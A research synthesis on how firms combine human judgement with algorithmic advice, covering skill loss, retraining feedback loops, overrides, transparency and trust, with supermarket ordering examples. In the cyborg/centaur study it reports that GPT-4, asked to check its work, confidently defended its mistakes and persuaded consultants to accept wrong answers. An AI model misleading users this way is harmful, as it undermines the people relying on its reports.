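The loss is greater when a firm combines several people's opinions, because mistakes cancel out only when people make different ones. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If advice raises each person's accuracy to 78% but they all give the same answers, the vote is right only 78% of the time. When Fügener, Grahl and their co-authors simulated groups using their experimental data, the groups with AI advice did far worse than the groups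 without it.

The same thing could happen to a supermarket chain that asks a hundred managers whether demand for bread is changing. If they have all looked at the system's forecast first, head office may get that forecast back a hundred times and mistake it for independent agreement. The researchers suggest personalising the advice so that people don't all reach the same answers, and this worked well in their tests.

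### Three ways of working with a language model

People given the same task can use the same AI very differently. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem and write a memo to a chief executive. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model and found three ways of working.

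| Way of working | Share of consultants | What they did | Effect on skill, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Worked with the AI on every part of the task, questioning and revising its answers | Learned to use AI and kept their professional skills |
| Centaur | 14% | Ran the analysis themselves and used the AI for selected parts | Deepened their professional skills but learned little about AI |
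| Self-automator | 27% | Gave the AI the whole task and accepted its work with few or no changes | Developed neither |

Centaurs recommended the right answer most often. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but the AI sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. When some of them asked it to check its work, it confidently defended its mistake. People can therefore work actively with an AI and still fail to catch its errors.

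The claims about skill are weaker than those about accuracy. One exercise can't show how a consultant's abilities change over several years. The consultants also chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with, and a self-automator told to work like a centaur might not do as well. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which would make fewer mistakes for a careful consultant to catch.

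However, the experiment reveals a measurement problem. A consultant who accepts the AI's first draft and one who accepts its tenth, after nine rounds of criticism, both appear in the records as having accepted its work. Candelon and colleagues therefore advise firms to look at how people reach a result as well as what they finally accept.

### Keeping people in practice

The evidence is mixed on regular practice without the system, the obvious remedy for skill loss. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and they found fewer adenomas on those days. Practice on the job may not help much if people treat it as a day without their usual support.

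Airline pilots have faced this problem for longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. Those whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks. An accountant's or a bread manager's skill is nearly all thinking of this kind, which suggests that paying attention to what the system does may matter as much as occasional practice without it.

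People can also make their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants in these conditions accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The experiment measured decisions on the spot, so it is better evidence about effort than about whether people keep their skills over months.

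Telling people about the risk seems less promising. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had received AI training. At the accounting firm, training and explanations were available for seven years, but the accountants ignored them because they had no immediate use for either.

The supermarket chain could give the manager practice at forecasting and test her skill at the same time. Each morning the ordering system could hide its forecast for one product until she had entered her own. The order would then follow the system's figure unless she gave a reason to change it, so her practice would not disrupt the shop's bread supply. From a year of records, the chain could see whether her forecasts were getting worse. It would also have some forecasts that the system had not influenced. She might type in any number to get past the screen,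 but the chain would soon notice by comparing her figures with actual sales.

This effort is worthwhile only for skills the firm would miss. If the ordering system failed for a week, a manager who had forgotten how to forecast could repeat last week's order and throw away some bread, but an accountant can't reuse an old tax report in the same way. The accounting firm could have asked its staff to work through a few old cases by hand before it switched systems, and it would have found the problem before the tax office did.

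## What happens when algorithms learn from the people who use them?

The supermarket chain may train next year's ordering system on this year's bread orders. The manager saw the current system's forecast before she placed each order, so the new system will learn partly from her judgement and partly from the old system's forecasts. She will then adjust the new system's forecasts, and her orders will become the training data for the next version. A firm that gives someone the final say may therefore also be choosing whose decisions the algorithm learns from.

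The chain could avoid much of the problem by training on loaves sold instead of loaves ordered, but many firms can't do the equivalent. A healthcare company building a system to diagnose patients has plenty of doctors' diagnoses, but it seldom has an independent record of what was wrong with each patient, because establishing that could take several specialists. So it trains the system on the doctors' diagnoses, including the wrong ones, and tests it by how often it agrees with the same doctors.

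### Where the loop settles

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes this loop with a single function. Let u be the quality of the current system, measured against the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, and let f(u) be the quality of the decisions people make with its help. The next version learns to copy those decisions, so its quality is f(u). It is better than the current version if people improve on the advice (f(u) > u) and worse if they make it worse (f(u) < u). The process settles where f(u) = u, because the new version is then only as good as the old one.

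In a hypothetical example, one firm starts with a mediocre system and has f(u) = 0.5u + 0.45, while another starts with an excellent system and has f(u) = 0.5u + 0.35.

| Version | First firm: system alone | First firm: staff with the system | Second firm: system alone | Second firm: staff with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.755 |
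| 3 | 0.855 | 0.878 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| In the long run | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second firm bought the better system but ended up with the worse one. Neither firm can calculate the numbers in this table, because that requires knowing the right answers. Each can see only how closely its system matches its staff. At both firms the difference in quality between system and staff halves with every version, so system and staff will probably agree more and more, and both firms could honestly report that their system is getting closer to expert judgement.

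If reviewers approve everything, review leaves quality unchanged, so f(u) = u at every level of quality. Each version of the algorithm then trains on the previous version's uncorrected output, and quality stays where it started. The firm therefore loses a source of improvement as well as a safeguard.

The function can also equal u at more than one point. Suppose staff improve on any system better than 0.80 but are misled by any system worse than that. A system launched at 0.82 will then improve, while one launched at 0.78 will get worse, even though they started out almost the same. Waiting a few months to launch a better version could therefore matter a great deal.

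The function f can also change. If the first firm's staff lost skill through relying on the system, as the accountants did, the firm's f might drop to that of the second firm. Quality would then fall from 0.90 to 0.80, then 0.75, and on towards 0.70, because the system would be learning from people who had lost their skill.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Each version copies the previous round's decisions perfectly, and in the examples above, people's performance depends only on how good the advice is. But two systems of equal quality can make different mistakes, and staff might catch one system's mistakes and miss the other's.

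### One round with knapsacks

To estimate f for a real task, Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, to get the most value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best choice exactly, so the researchers could score any answer as a percentage of the best possible value.

Of the 1,408 people in the UK who completed the study, the analysis included 1,289 and excluded those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Participants had three minutes for each of ten 18-item problems. Some received no advice, and others saw the recommendations of one of six models, which scored between 72% and 92% on their own.

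People without advice scored 90.9%, those with the weakest model scored 89.4%, and those with the strongest scored 92.6%. The difference between the first two scores could be chance. People improved on the weakest model by more than 17 percentage points and on the strongest by about half a point, which was too small a gain to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that a loop starting anywhere in this range would probably settle at around 92%.

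The function f was nearly flat, since a model 20 points better raised the quality of people's decisions by only about 3 points. If f is a straight line between the two ends, a system that starts at 72% reaches 89% after one retraining and 92% after two. A firm could therefore start with a system much worse than its staff and lose little in the long run. But it wouldn't gain much either, because people already scored almost 91% by themselves.

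Participants sometimes submitted the less valuable of the two loads, even though the screen showed the value of both their own and the recommended one. As the models improved, people followed the advice more often, but those who departed from it were more likely to do worse as a result. If the software had simply submitted whichever load was worth more, f would have been higher and the loop would have settled at a better level. That remedy works only when software can score an answer immediately, which isn't possible for a bread order when it is placed.

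Bonuses didn't raise scores. People without a bonus scored 89.7%, and those who earned up to 20p for each percentage point above 70% scored between 88.6% and 90%. The researchers tested bonuses only on people who received no advice, so bonuses might still affect how carefully people check a recommendation.

The experiment covered one round, and nobody retrained a model on the participants' answers, so the upward path to 92% is a projection. The six models had learned from perfectly solved problems, and their mistakes may differ from those of a model that learned from people. The experiment also gives no reason to expect an upward path in diagnosis or hiring, where people cannot compare two answers at a glance.

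### How lending bias passes into a model

A system can learn people's prejudices along with their skill. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies an online platform for very small loans, where human evaluators favoured women, and separates two causes of that bias. An evaluator with a *preference-based* bias would rather lend to a woman even if she and a man are equally likely to repay. One with a *belief-based* bias misjudges how likely each is to repay.

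A single decision isn't enough to tell a mistaken belief from a preference, because both lead to more loans for women. But borrowers often returned to the platform, and evaluators could see how they had repaid earlier loans. That evidence should weaken a mistaken belief but not necessarily a preference. Hu and her co-authors used a statistical model of how evaluators' decisions changed and found both biases. In their simulations, removing either one made lending fairer and raised the platform's profit, mainly because more men who would have repaid got loans.

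The researchers then trained algorithms to predict default, using the real data and versions with some or all of the bias removed. Even algorithms with no instructions about fairness were less biased than the evaluators. Removing both biases from the data made the algorithms fairer still, but the improvement differed significantly between new and returning applicants, so a lender would need to check the two groups separately.

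The algorithms may have reduced the bias because of what they were trained to predict. Suppose evaluators lend to women with at least a 70% chance of repaying but to men only above 80%. A system trained to copy approvals will learn both thresholds. A system trained on repayments has no basis for scoring men lower, because the men who got loans repaid at least as reliably as the women. It will still have little data on men between 70% and 80%, because none of them got a loan. The evidence that the algorithms reduced the bias comes from simulations on past data, and the platform did not run the retrained algorithms on new applicants.

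### When an override hides the answer

Training on outcomes instead of decisions helps only if the firm observes the outcomes, and an override can prevent that. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a person who supervises a machine and wants to find out which of them is better. In its example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy, and she learns whether the patient had the disease only if she takes one.

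When the doctor and the machine disagree, what she finds out depends on whom she follows.

| Machine recommends | Doctor's own view | If she follows herself | If she follows the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | No biopsy | Nobody learns who was right | The result shows who was right |
| No biopsy | Biopsy | The result shows who was right | Nobody learns who was right |

A doctor who distrusts a diagnostic algorithm never tests its warnings, so she sees only the cases in which it would have left the patient alone. A doctor who trusts it checks its warnings but never learns about the diseases it missed. Either doctor could find out how reliable the algorithm is by taking some biopsies purely as a test, but with so much at stake, she does what seems best for each patient.

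De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a person may never reach a conclusion. She may keep overruling the machine regularly without ever dismissing it. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it is not. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out in *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* that people who keep overruling a machine are not necessarily averse to algorithms. Their work may not give them the evidence they need to judge the machine.

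Hospitals do learn about some missed diseases when patients come back, so the model overstates how little they find out. Still, bread orders give similarly one-sided evidence, because when a store sells out, the chain can't tell how many more loaves it would have sold. If the chain scored the manager's overrides only on days with bread left over, it would mostly be judging the ones that raised the order.

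A firm can keep a mistaken belief about a group of people in the same way. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a model by Komiyama and Noda (2024) in which an unprejudiced firm hires from two equally able groups, one much smaller than the other. The firm has less information about the smaller group and may underestimate its members, so it hires few of them and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A temporary subsidy for hiring from the smaller group solves this because the firm hires more of its members and gathers the missing evidence.

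### Authority that follows the track record

If a firm does observe outcomes, it can let the algorithm's authority rise and fall with its results. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a rule for doing so. The firm keeps an independent reference method alongside the AI and acts on a weighted average of the two:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference

Suppose the AI recommends 140 loaves and the reference, last year's sales for the same week, is 160. With α at 0.25 the shop orders 155, and with α at 0.75 it orders 145. The policy uses Bayesian statistics to keep updating its estimate of current conditions, and chooses α based on the AI's past results, the remaining uncertainty and how much a wrong order would cost. It gives little weight to the AI's reported confidence, because a language model should not gain authority just by starting to report 95% confidence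 in everything.

The paper compares this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed α and a rule that follows the AI whenever its stated confidence passes a threshold. In simulations, the adaptive policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, it did worse than a simpler policy that pulled every decision towards the reference method, so a firm with good reason to think its AI is poor can use the simpler policy.

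The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive policy, because the paper scores all six by the objective this policy is built to maximise. The paper's other test, a replay of past financial markets, also suits it. Share prices are available every day whatever the investor did, so the AI's record is complete. In the biopsy example, the record would depend on who had made the decisions, and a rule that reduced the AI's authority after a bad month could also hide any later improvement. In settings like that, a firm would have to follow the AI in a few randomly chosen cases to keep its record unbiased.

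### Advice for people who will not always take it

An algorithm can also adapt to people by changing what it recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) observe in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that designers usually calculate the best decision and recommend it as if everyone would comply. In their model, a person follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise does what they did before the algorithm was introduced. The designer should then choose the advice that gives the best results for that mix of old and new behavior.

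This matters when one decision depends on the next. Suppose the ordering system wants the shop to take no milk on Monday, sell what is in the cold store, and take a double delivery on Tuesday. If the manager follows both steps, the shop saves £100. If she follows the first but places her usual order on Tuesday, it runs short and loses £300. If she ignores the first step, nothing changes. The expected gain is

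θ × [100θ − 300(1 − θ)]

This is £54 at θ = 0.9 but a loss of £14 at θ = 0.7, where the chain would have been better off without the system. Suppose the chain also has a modest plan that needs only one step and saves £40 whenever she follows it. The ambitious plan is then better only when θ is above 0.85. If the shortage cost £3,000 instead of £300, the ambitious plan would lose money even with a manager who followed 95% of the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove more generally that even rare departures can make ideal advice arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm acting alone and the old way of working.

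They recommend that firms test an algorithm at several levels of compliance before they deploy it. Their own evidence is mathematical and numerical, but they describe a company that did something similar. At Alibaba's warehouses in China, a system recommended a box size for each order, and workers often chose another. Some chose a smaller box because the system did not account for clothes folding and soft goods compressing. Others seem to have chosen a larger one to save effort. Researchers predicted which recommendations workers were likely to overrule and changed them. Departures from the advice fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

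The warehouse also shows why a system shouldn't copy every override. When workers chose a smaller box, their choice reflected something about the goods, but when they chose a larger one, it was mostly for convenience. A model that learned to imitate both would routinely waste cardboard. Tailoring advice to get a response carries a risk too, because the system no longer gives its best estimate, as with the hotel software that exaggerated its price changes. A manager who treats an adjusted figure as a forecast may correct for something the system has already allowed for.

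### Who should go first

If a human and an AI each build on what the other has done, the order matters. Sen and Jakkaraju give a mechanism for their finding that an AI does best when it follows a capable human. In their simulation, a task is a chain of small steps, each of which succeeds (1) or fails (0). The next step succeeds if a weighted average of recent results is at least 0.5.

Suppose an AI and a human each receive five results from the other. The AI weights them equally, while the human weights them from 1 for the oldest to 5 for the newest.

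| Inherited results, oldest first | Equal weights (AI) | More weight on recent results (human) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | Average 0.6; every later step succeeds | Average 0.4; every later step fails |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | Average 0.4; every later step fails | Average 0.6; every later step succeeds |

The AI continues the dominant pattern in the work it inherits, so it preserves a good human's successes but also a poor human's failures. Random search does better than the AI after a poor human because a random choice succeeds half the time. The simulated human responds quickly to a change but discards most of what came before. When the AI went first, it generated over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human then used.

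This goes against the common practice of having an AI produce options for a person to choose from. In Sen and Jakkaraju's example, an analyst who first specifies exactly which relationship to test gets more from a language model than one who asks it to analyse the data and then chooses among the results.

The researchers acknowledge that the result follows almost directly from the weights, and that real AI systems don't update by averaging a window of past results. Their test on real data is suggestive at best. They predicted how share prices reacted to 33,860 merger announcements, fitting models on the earlier half and testing them on the later half. When theory guided the choice of variables and an algorithm refined the model, the forecasts were on average 0.17% worse than predicting the past average. When an algorithm searched all the variables first, they were 0.19% worse. Nine of the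 ten expert-first models beat the algorithm-first one, but only three of the ten comparisons were statistically significant. The "human" who went second was a statistical filter, so the test did not involve a person choosing from an AI's options.

If the manager forecasts before seeing the system's advice, she stays in practice. More importantly, the chain can then train the system on a figure that its advice hasn't influenced.

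### Systems built to teach and learn

In the loops discussed so far, learning is a by-product of work. Te'eni and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, argue that designers should plan for both people and machines to learn. They built a system called Fusion to classify messages on internet forums about drug trafficking and hacking. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier account of the system, explains that neither could do this well alone because experts can't keep up with the number of messages and models miss the context needed to interpret them.

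In Fusion, an expert and a model exchange feedback on how they classified the messages, and each revises its understanding before the next round. In the bread example, a manager might enter "sports day" as her reason for ordering 180, and the system would show her the sales from the last three sports days. She might learn that such days add 15 loaves instead of 40, and the system would learn to prompt her about the school calendar. In experiments over eight learning cycles, both the people and the models got better at classifying messages.

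Eight cycles show that mutual improvement is possible in a narrow task with willing experts, but over several years, staff would leave and drug dealers would change their slang. *Socioduality* (2026), a theoretical paper that discusses this work, points out that when two sides keep responding to each other, they may also drift apart or stop improving.

Teaching people can also increase their error while they learn, and *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* calculates the increase in a simple case. An algorithm chooses which of three medical tests to show a doctor. The tests' true weights in estimating the patient's risk are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to her expected squared error, while including it adds the square of the difference between her weight and the true one. With only the second and third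 tests, her expected squared error is 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925. With all three, it is 0.5² + 0.05² = 0.2525, because she badly overrates the first test.

For a single patient, then, the algorithm should hide the most informative test. But suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. From the second patient on, her error is zero if she sees all three tests and 0.09 if the first test stays hidden. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests (0.2525) than with two (0.2725). An algorithm designed to maximise accuracy today will keep hiding the test, so she will never learn its weight. One designed for the long run will show it, even though some decisions will be worse at the start. In medicine, the first patient bears the risk of a worse decision while the doctor learns, so a hospital might prefer to teach on old cases.

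*Humanwashing* (2026) raises the more basic objection that systems which learn from people's feedback are nowhere near ready for decisions with serious consequences, and that a learning loop is not designed for oversight. The second point matters for firms that describe staff corrections as a safeguard. If a bank employee marks a refusal as wrong and the system uses that to improve next month's version, the applicant still doesn't get the loan. The paper is probably right about the readiness of systems designed for mutual learning, but a firm can create a loop just by retraining an ordinary model on records of its staff's decisions.

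### What companies have yet to measure

There is very little evidence from companies over several rounds of retraining, and the closest cases cover only part of the loop. At Alibaba, researchers adapted the advice to the workers once. The customer-support system described earlier had learned from the best agents, whose own work then got slightly worse. A later version trained on those agents' newer chats would learn from slightly worse examples, partly written by the earlier version, but the study did not measure the effect of such retraining.

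A firm could test for itself whether its feedback loop is making decisions better or worse. The supermarket chain could keep running last year's version without showing anyone its forecasts, and compare both versions' forecasts with the number of loaves sold on days when the shelf did not run empty. The healthcare company could pay specialists to establish the right diagnosis for a few hundred patients, then test every new version on those cases, along with some doctors working without the algorithm's advice. It would need to replace some of the patients each year as diseases and treatments change. It would also have to keep them out of the training data, or a new version might score well only because it had been trained on the answers.

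## Does explaining the algorithm help people judge when to overrule it?

The chain decides how much to tell the manager about the bread order before it reaches her screen. So far she has seen only a number, 140 loaves. The chain could also show her which inputs the system uses, how uncertain its estimate is, or why it arrived at 140. People call all of these transparency, but each gives her different information.

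| What the chain shows | Example | What the manager can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "Uses past sales, weekday and weather" | The system doesn't know about the school's sports day |
| Confidence | "80% chance of selling between 125 and 155" | How far to rely on today's forecast |
| Reasons | "15 more for Friday, 5 fewer for rain" | Whether the system has treated a fact sensibly |

Any of these might help her change the order on the sports day and leave it alone on an ordinary Tuesday. But it might only make her more willing to confirm whatever the system recommends.

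### Splitting the difference

People who see an algorithm's forecast tend to average it with their own, using the same weights every time. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice weighting. As a formula, it is

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

where w stays the same whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

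Suppose the manager expects to sell 140 yoghurts, the system forecasts 100, and she gives the two figures equal weight, which makes her forecast 120. If she knows of a promotion that the system doesn't account for, and demand is 140, she has followed the system too closely and is 20 short. If she knows nothing extra, and demand is 100, she has departed from it needlessly and has 20 left over. She should have used a w of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If there is a promotion on one day in ten, averaging the two figures leaves her off by 20 every day. Copying the system would leave her off by 40 on one day in ten, an average of 4 a day.

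In their first experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people online an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's using fixed weights, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it used them. A third experiment encouraged people not to average at all, and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

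A list of the algorithm's inputs helps because it shows people which facts only they have. A manager who sees "weather" on the list has no reason to cut the order again for rain, the double counting that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. If the list doesn't include school events, she knows she has to account for the sports day herself.

The chain could go further and ask her only how much to add for the promotion. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use. It proves that when people make random errors, asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions. Suppose the manager's estimate of ordinary sales is typically off by 10 and her estimate of the promotion's effect by 5. If these errors are independent, her complete forecast is typically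 off by about 11, the square root of 10² + 5². If she estimates only the promotion's effect and the system forecasts ordinary sales, the total is more accurate whenever the system forecasts ordinary sales better than she does.

Real systems can have too many inputs for staff to read. The Chinese lender's AI used more than 20,000 variables. A firm could instead list information that its staff often have and its system lacks, such as local events or a supplier's plans, but it would have to keep the list up to date. If head office added the school calendar to the forecast in June without updating the list on the manager's screen, the manager would add loaves for a sports day that the forecast already included.

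### How sure the system is

The evidence is mixed on whether showing people the AI's confidence helps them. Seeing the AI's probability helped people who had to judge every statement in a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but on average it did not help radiologists in another experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. In both experiments the probability was itself the advice, so neither shows the effect of adding a confidence figure to a recommendation.

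Seeing a confidence figure also won't help the manager remember the sports day or correct any overconfidence in her own judgement. A firm with reliable figures will probably gain more by using them to sort cases, as described earlier, than by displaying them.

### Reasons and agreement

Researchers have put most of their effort into explaining why an algorithm reached its result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments found by February 2022. In 11 comparisons, people who saw an explanation with the AI's advice were 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than people who saw only the advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30, so the average effect could easily be zero. People with explained advice were 0.59 standard deviations more accurate than people with no AI, but the advice alone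 could account for that. The larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments up to mid-2023, also found no significant benefit from explanations.

The effect varies widely around these averages. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. They also defined explanations broadly, counting certainty figures as well as highlighted words, decision rules and similar past cases. The experiments took place before people could question a language model about its answer. Being able to do so may help less than it seems, because some of the consultants described earlier asked GPT-4 to check its work and its replies persuaded them to accept its mistakes.

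Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether people have learned when to overrule an algorithm. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes a reviewer more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. The reviewer's average accuracy can rise because the system is usually right, even though the reviewer now catches fewer of its errors.

| | Correct advice she follows (of 80) | Wrong advice she rejects (of 20) | Right decisions |
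|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| With the explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 |

Her accuracy has risen by six points, but she now catches fewer of the system's mistakes, and the system alone would have got 80 right. If the firm looked only at the rise in her accuracy, it might call the explanation a success. Schemmer and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

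A firm can get people to follow an algorithm more often without explaining how it works. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025) in which people estimated Airbnb prices. They relied more on an algorithm when the researchers described it as incorporating human expertise, especially if their pay was fixed, but that description gave them no way to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

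Explanations can also encourage people to meddle. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (2022) warns that people may overestimate how well they understand an algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) tested three designs that revealed different amounts about how a forecast was built from components such as the long-term trend and the time of year. Showing people the components reduced harmful adjustments, perhaps because a manager who can see that the forecast already includes 15 extra loaves for Friday won't add them again. But letting people change the components led to the most harmful adjustments. People were most satisfied with the design that showed no components, so choosing a design by staff satisfaction would not have minimized harmful adjustments.

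### Loan officers and contradictions

Explanations are more useful when they expose a mistake. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

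Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections. Evaluators whose own decisions differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but their joint decisions with it were no better. A lender therefore can't expect much from hiring people just because they decide differently from its algorithm.

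Seeing a rationale that contradicted the algorithm's recommendation made evaluators more likely to disagree with the recommendation, and more likely to be right when they did. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. According to Lu, seeing the rationale barely changed how often evaluators overruled the algorithm, but it made them more selective. They approved creditworthy applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without approving significantly more bad loans.

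Contradictory reasons justify a second look at an algorithm's decision, but they don't always justify overruling it. Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and its reasons look contradictory in 30 of its 100 mistakes and 45 of its correct decisions. An evaluator who reversed all 75 would correct 30 mistakes and introduce 45 new ones. If she investigated the 75 cases instead and decided 80% of them correctly, she would get 60 right, compared with the algorithm's 45.

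An evaluator can investigate only if she has enough information to work with. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of this and related research, reports that showing evaluators the rationale increased the joint gain when they had rich information but reduced it when they had little. It also describes a microloan experiment by Lu and Zhang (2025) with a similar result. People given only extensive information or only explanations did not improve on the machine, but people given both reduced defaults. The explanations seem to have prompted evaluators to connect the highlighted facts with others they had overlooked. The two experiments share authors and a type of lending, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would.

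### Radiologists facing an unexplained second opinion

Doctors can sometimes check an algorithm that gives no reasons. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in 2019 observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In each department, the radiologists formed their own view before opening an AI tool's result, which disagreed with theirs in most of the cases observed. None of the tools explained its results, and the disagreements left radiologists in all three departments less certain.

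Only the lung specialists regularly worked the AI's results into their diagnoses. Their tool circled possible nodules, small spots that can be cancerous, on a CT scan. The doctors could then zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look up older scans. One doctor faced with three circles he hadn't expected examined each, accepted two and rejected the third. The tool also helped with these doctors' main worry, missing a nodule, since a missed nodule is much easier to assess once it has been circled.

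The breast specialists had a similar tool that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, but they mostly dismissed its marks after a quick look. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. Each assessed over 100 patients a day, at under three minutes per patient, so spending one more minute on each patient's AI result would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. They also found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was cancerous than to spot it, and the marks gave them little help with that judgment.

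Doctors in the third department estimated the age of children's bones by comparing a single X-ray of the hand with a textbook that showed one standard image per year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they could only look at the same X-ray and book again, and they rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when people accept or ignore an AI without engaging with it, the result is close to automation. That fits people who accept everything, but the breast and bone specialists mostly ignored their tools, which is closer to a doctor deciding alone. The study can't show which specialists were right to accept or ignore the AI, because the hospital lacked full records of how patients fared later. The lung specialists may have accepted some wrong suggestions, and the breast specialists may have saved time by ignoring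 useless ones.

Better explanations might have helped the bone specialists a little. The software could have highlighted the parts of the hand that most affected its estimate, but the hospital had not installed that feature. The doctors wanted to know whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, because some of them gave those bones less weight. Seeing the wrist highlighted would have given them a reason to doubt the estimate. Better explanations would not have given the breast specialists more time for each patient.

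### Choosing what to show

Of the three kinds of transparency, a list of inputs seems most likely to improve decisions when staff have information the algorithm lacks, although the direct evidence comes from online experiments, not firms. Confidence figures help people decide how much to rely on an algorithm if the figures are accurate. Reasons improve decisions when people have the time and independent evidence to check them. Otherwise, reasons are more likely to change how often people agree with the algorithm than how well they choose when to disagree.

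The supermarket chain could test this with the planted errors described earlier. It could show half its managers the reasons behind each forecast and the other half only the inputs, then count how often each group changes absurd orders and sound ones. The explanations help if managers who see them change more of the absurd orders without changing more of the sound ones. If those managers change fewer of both, the explanations have made them trust the system more, which makes them less useful as a check on it.

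## Do people trust a decision more, and think it fairer, when a person makes it?

The supermarket chain's customers, job applicants and shelf-stackers never see the explanation of the forecast on the manager's screen. They usually learn only who made a decision and how it affected them. If they trust decisions more when a person makes them, a firm may have a reason to keep a person involved even where that person adds no information. But a procedure can seem fair and still treat one group worse than another, so evidence about what people think of a decision can't show whether the result is fair.

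### Bank customers and a banker's name

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Then 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. The advisers had the final say over the advice and earned money for accurate recommendations.

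The bankers changed the AI's recommendations 30% of the time. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI did, so they had no private information to add.

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches received €100 to invest in each of ten loans, and a lottery decided who would be paid for one of their decisions. They decided once without advice and once with it. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the banker's advice without hearing about the AI.

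On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they thought a banker was involved and 68% of the time if they thought it came from an AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, a banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow it. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the 9-point increase could be due to chance.

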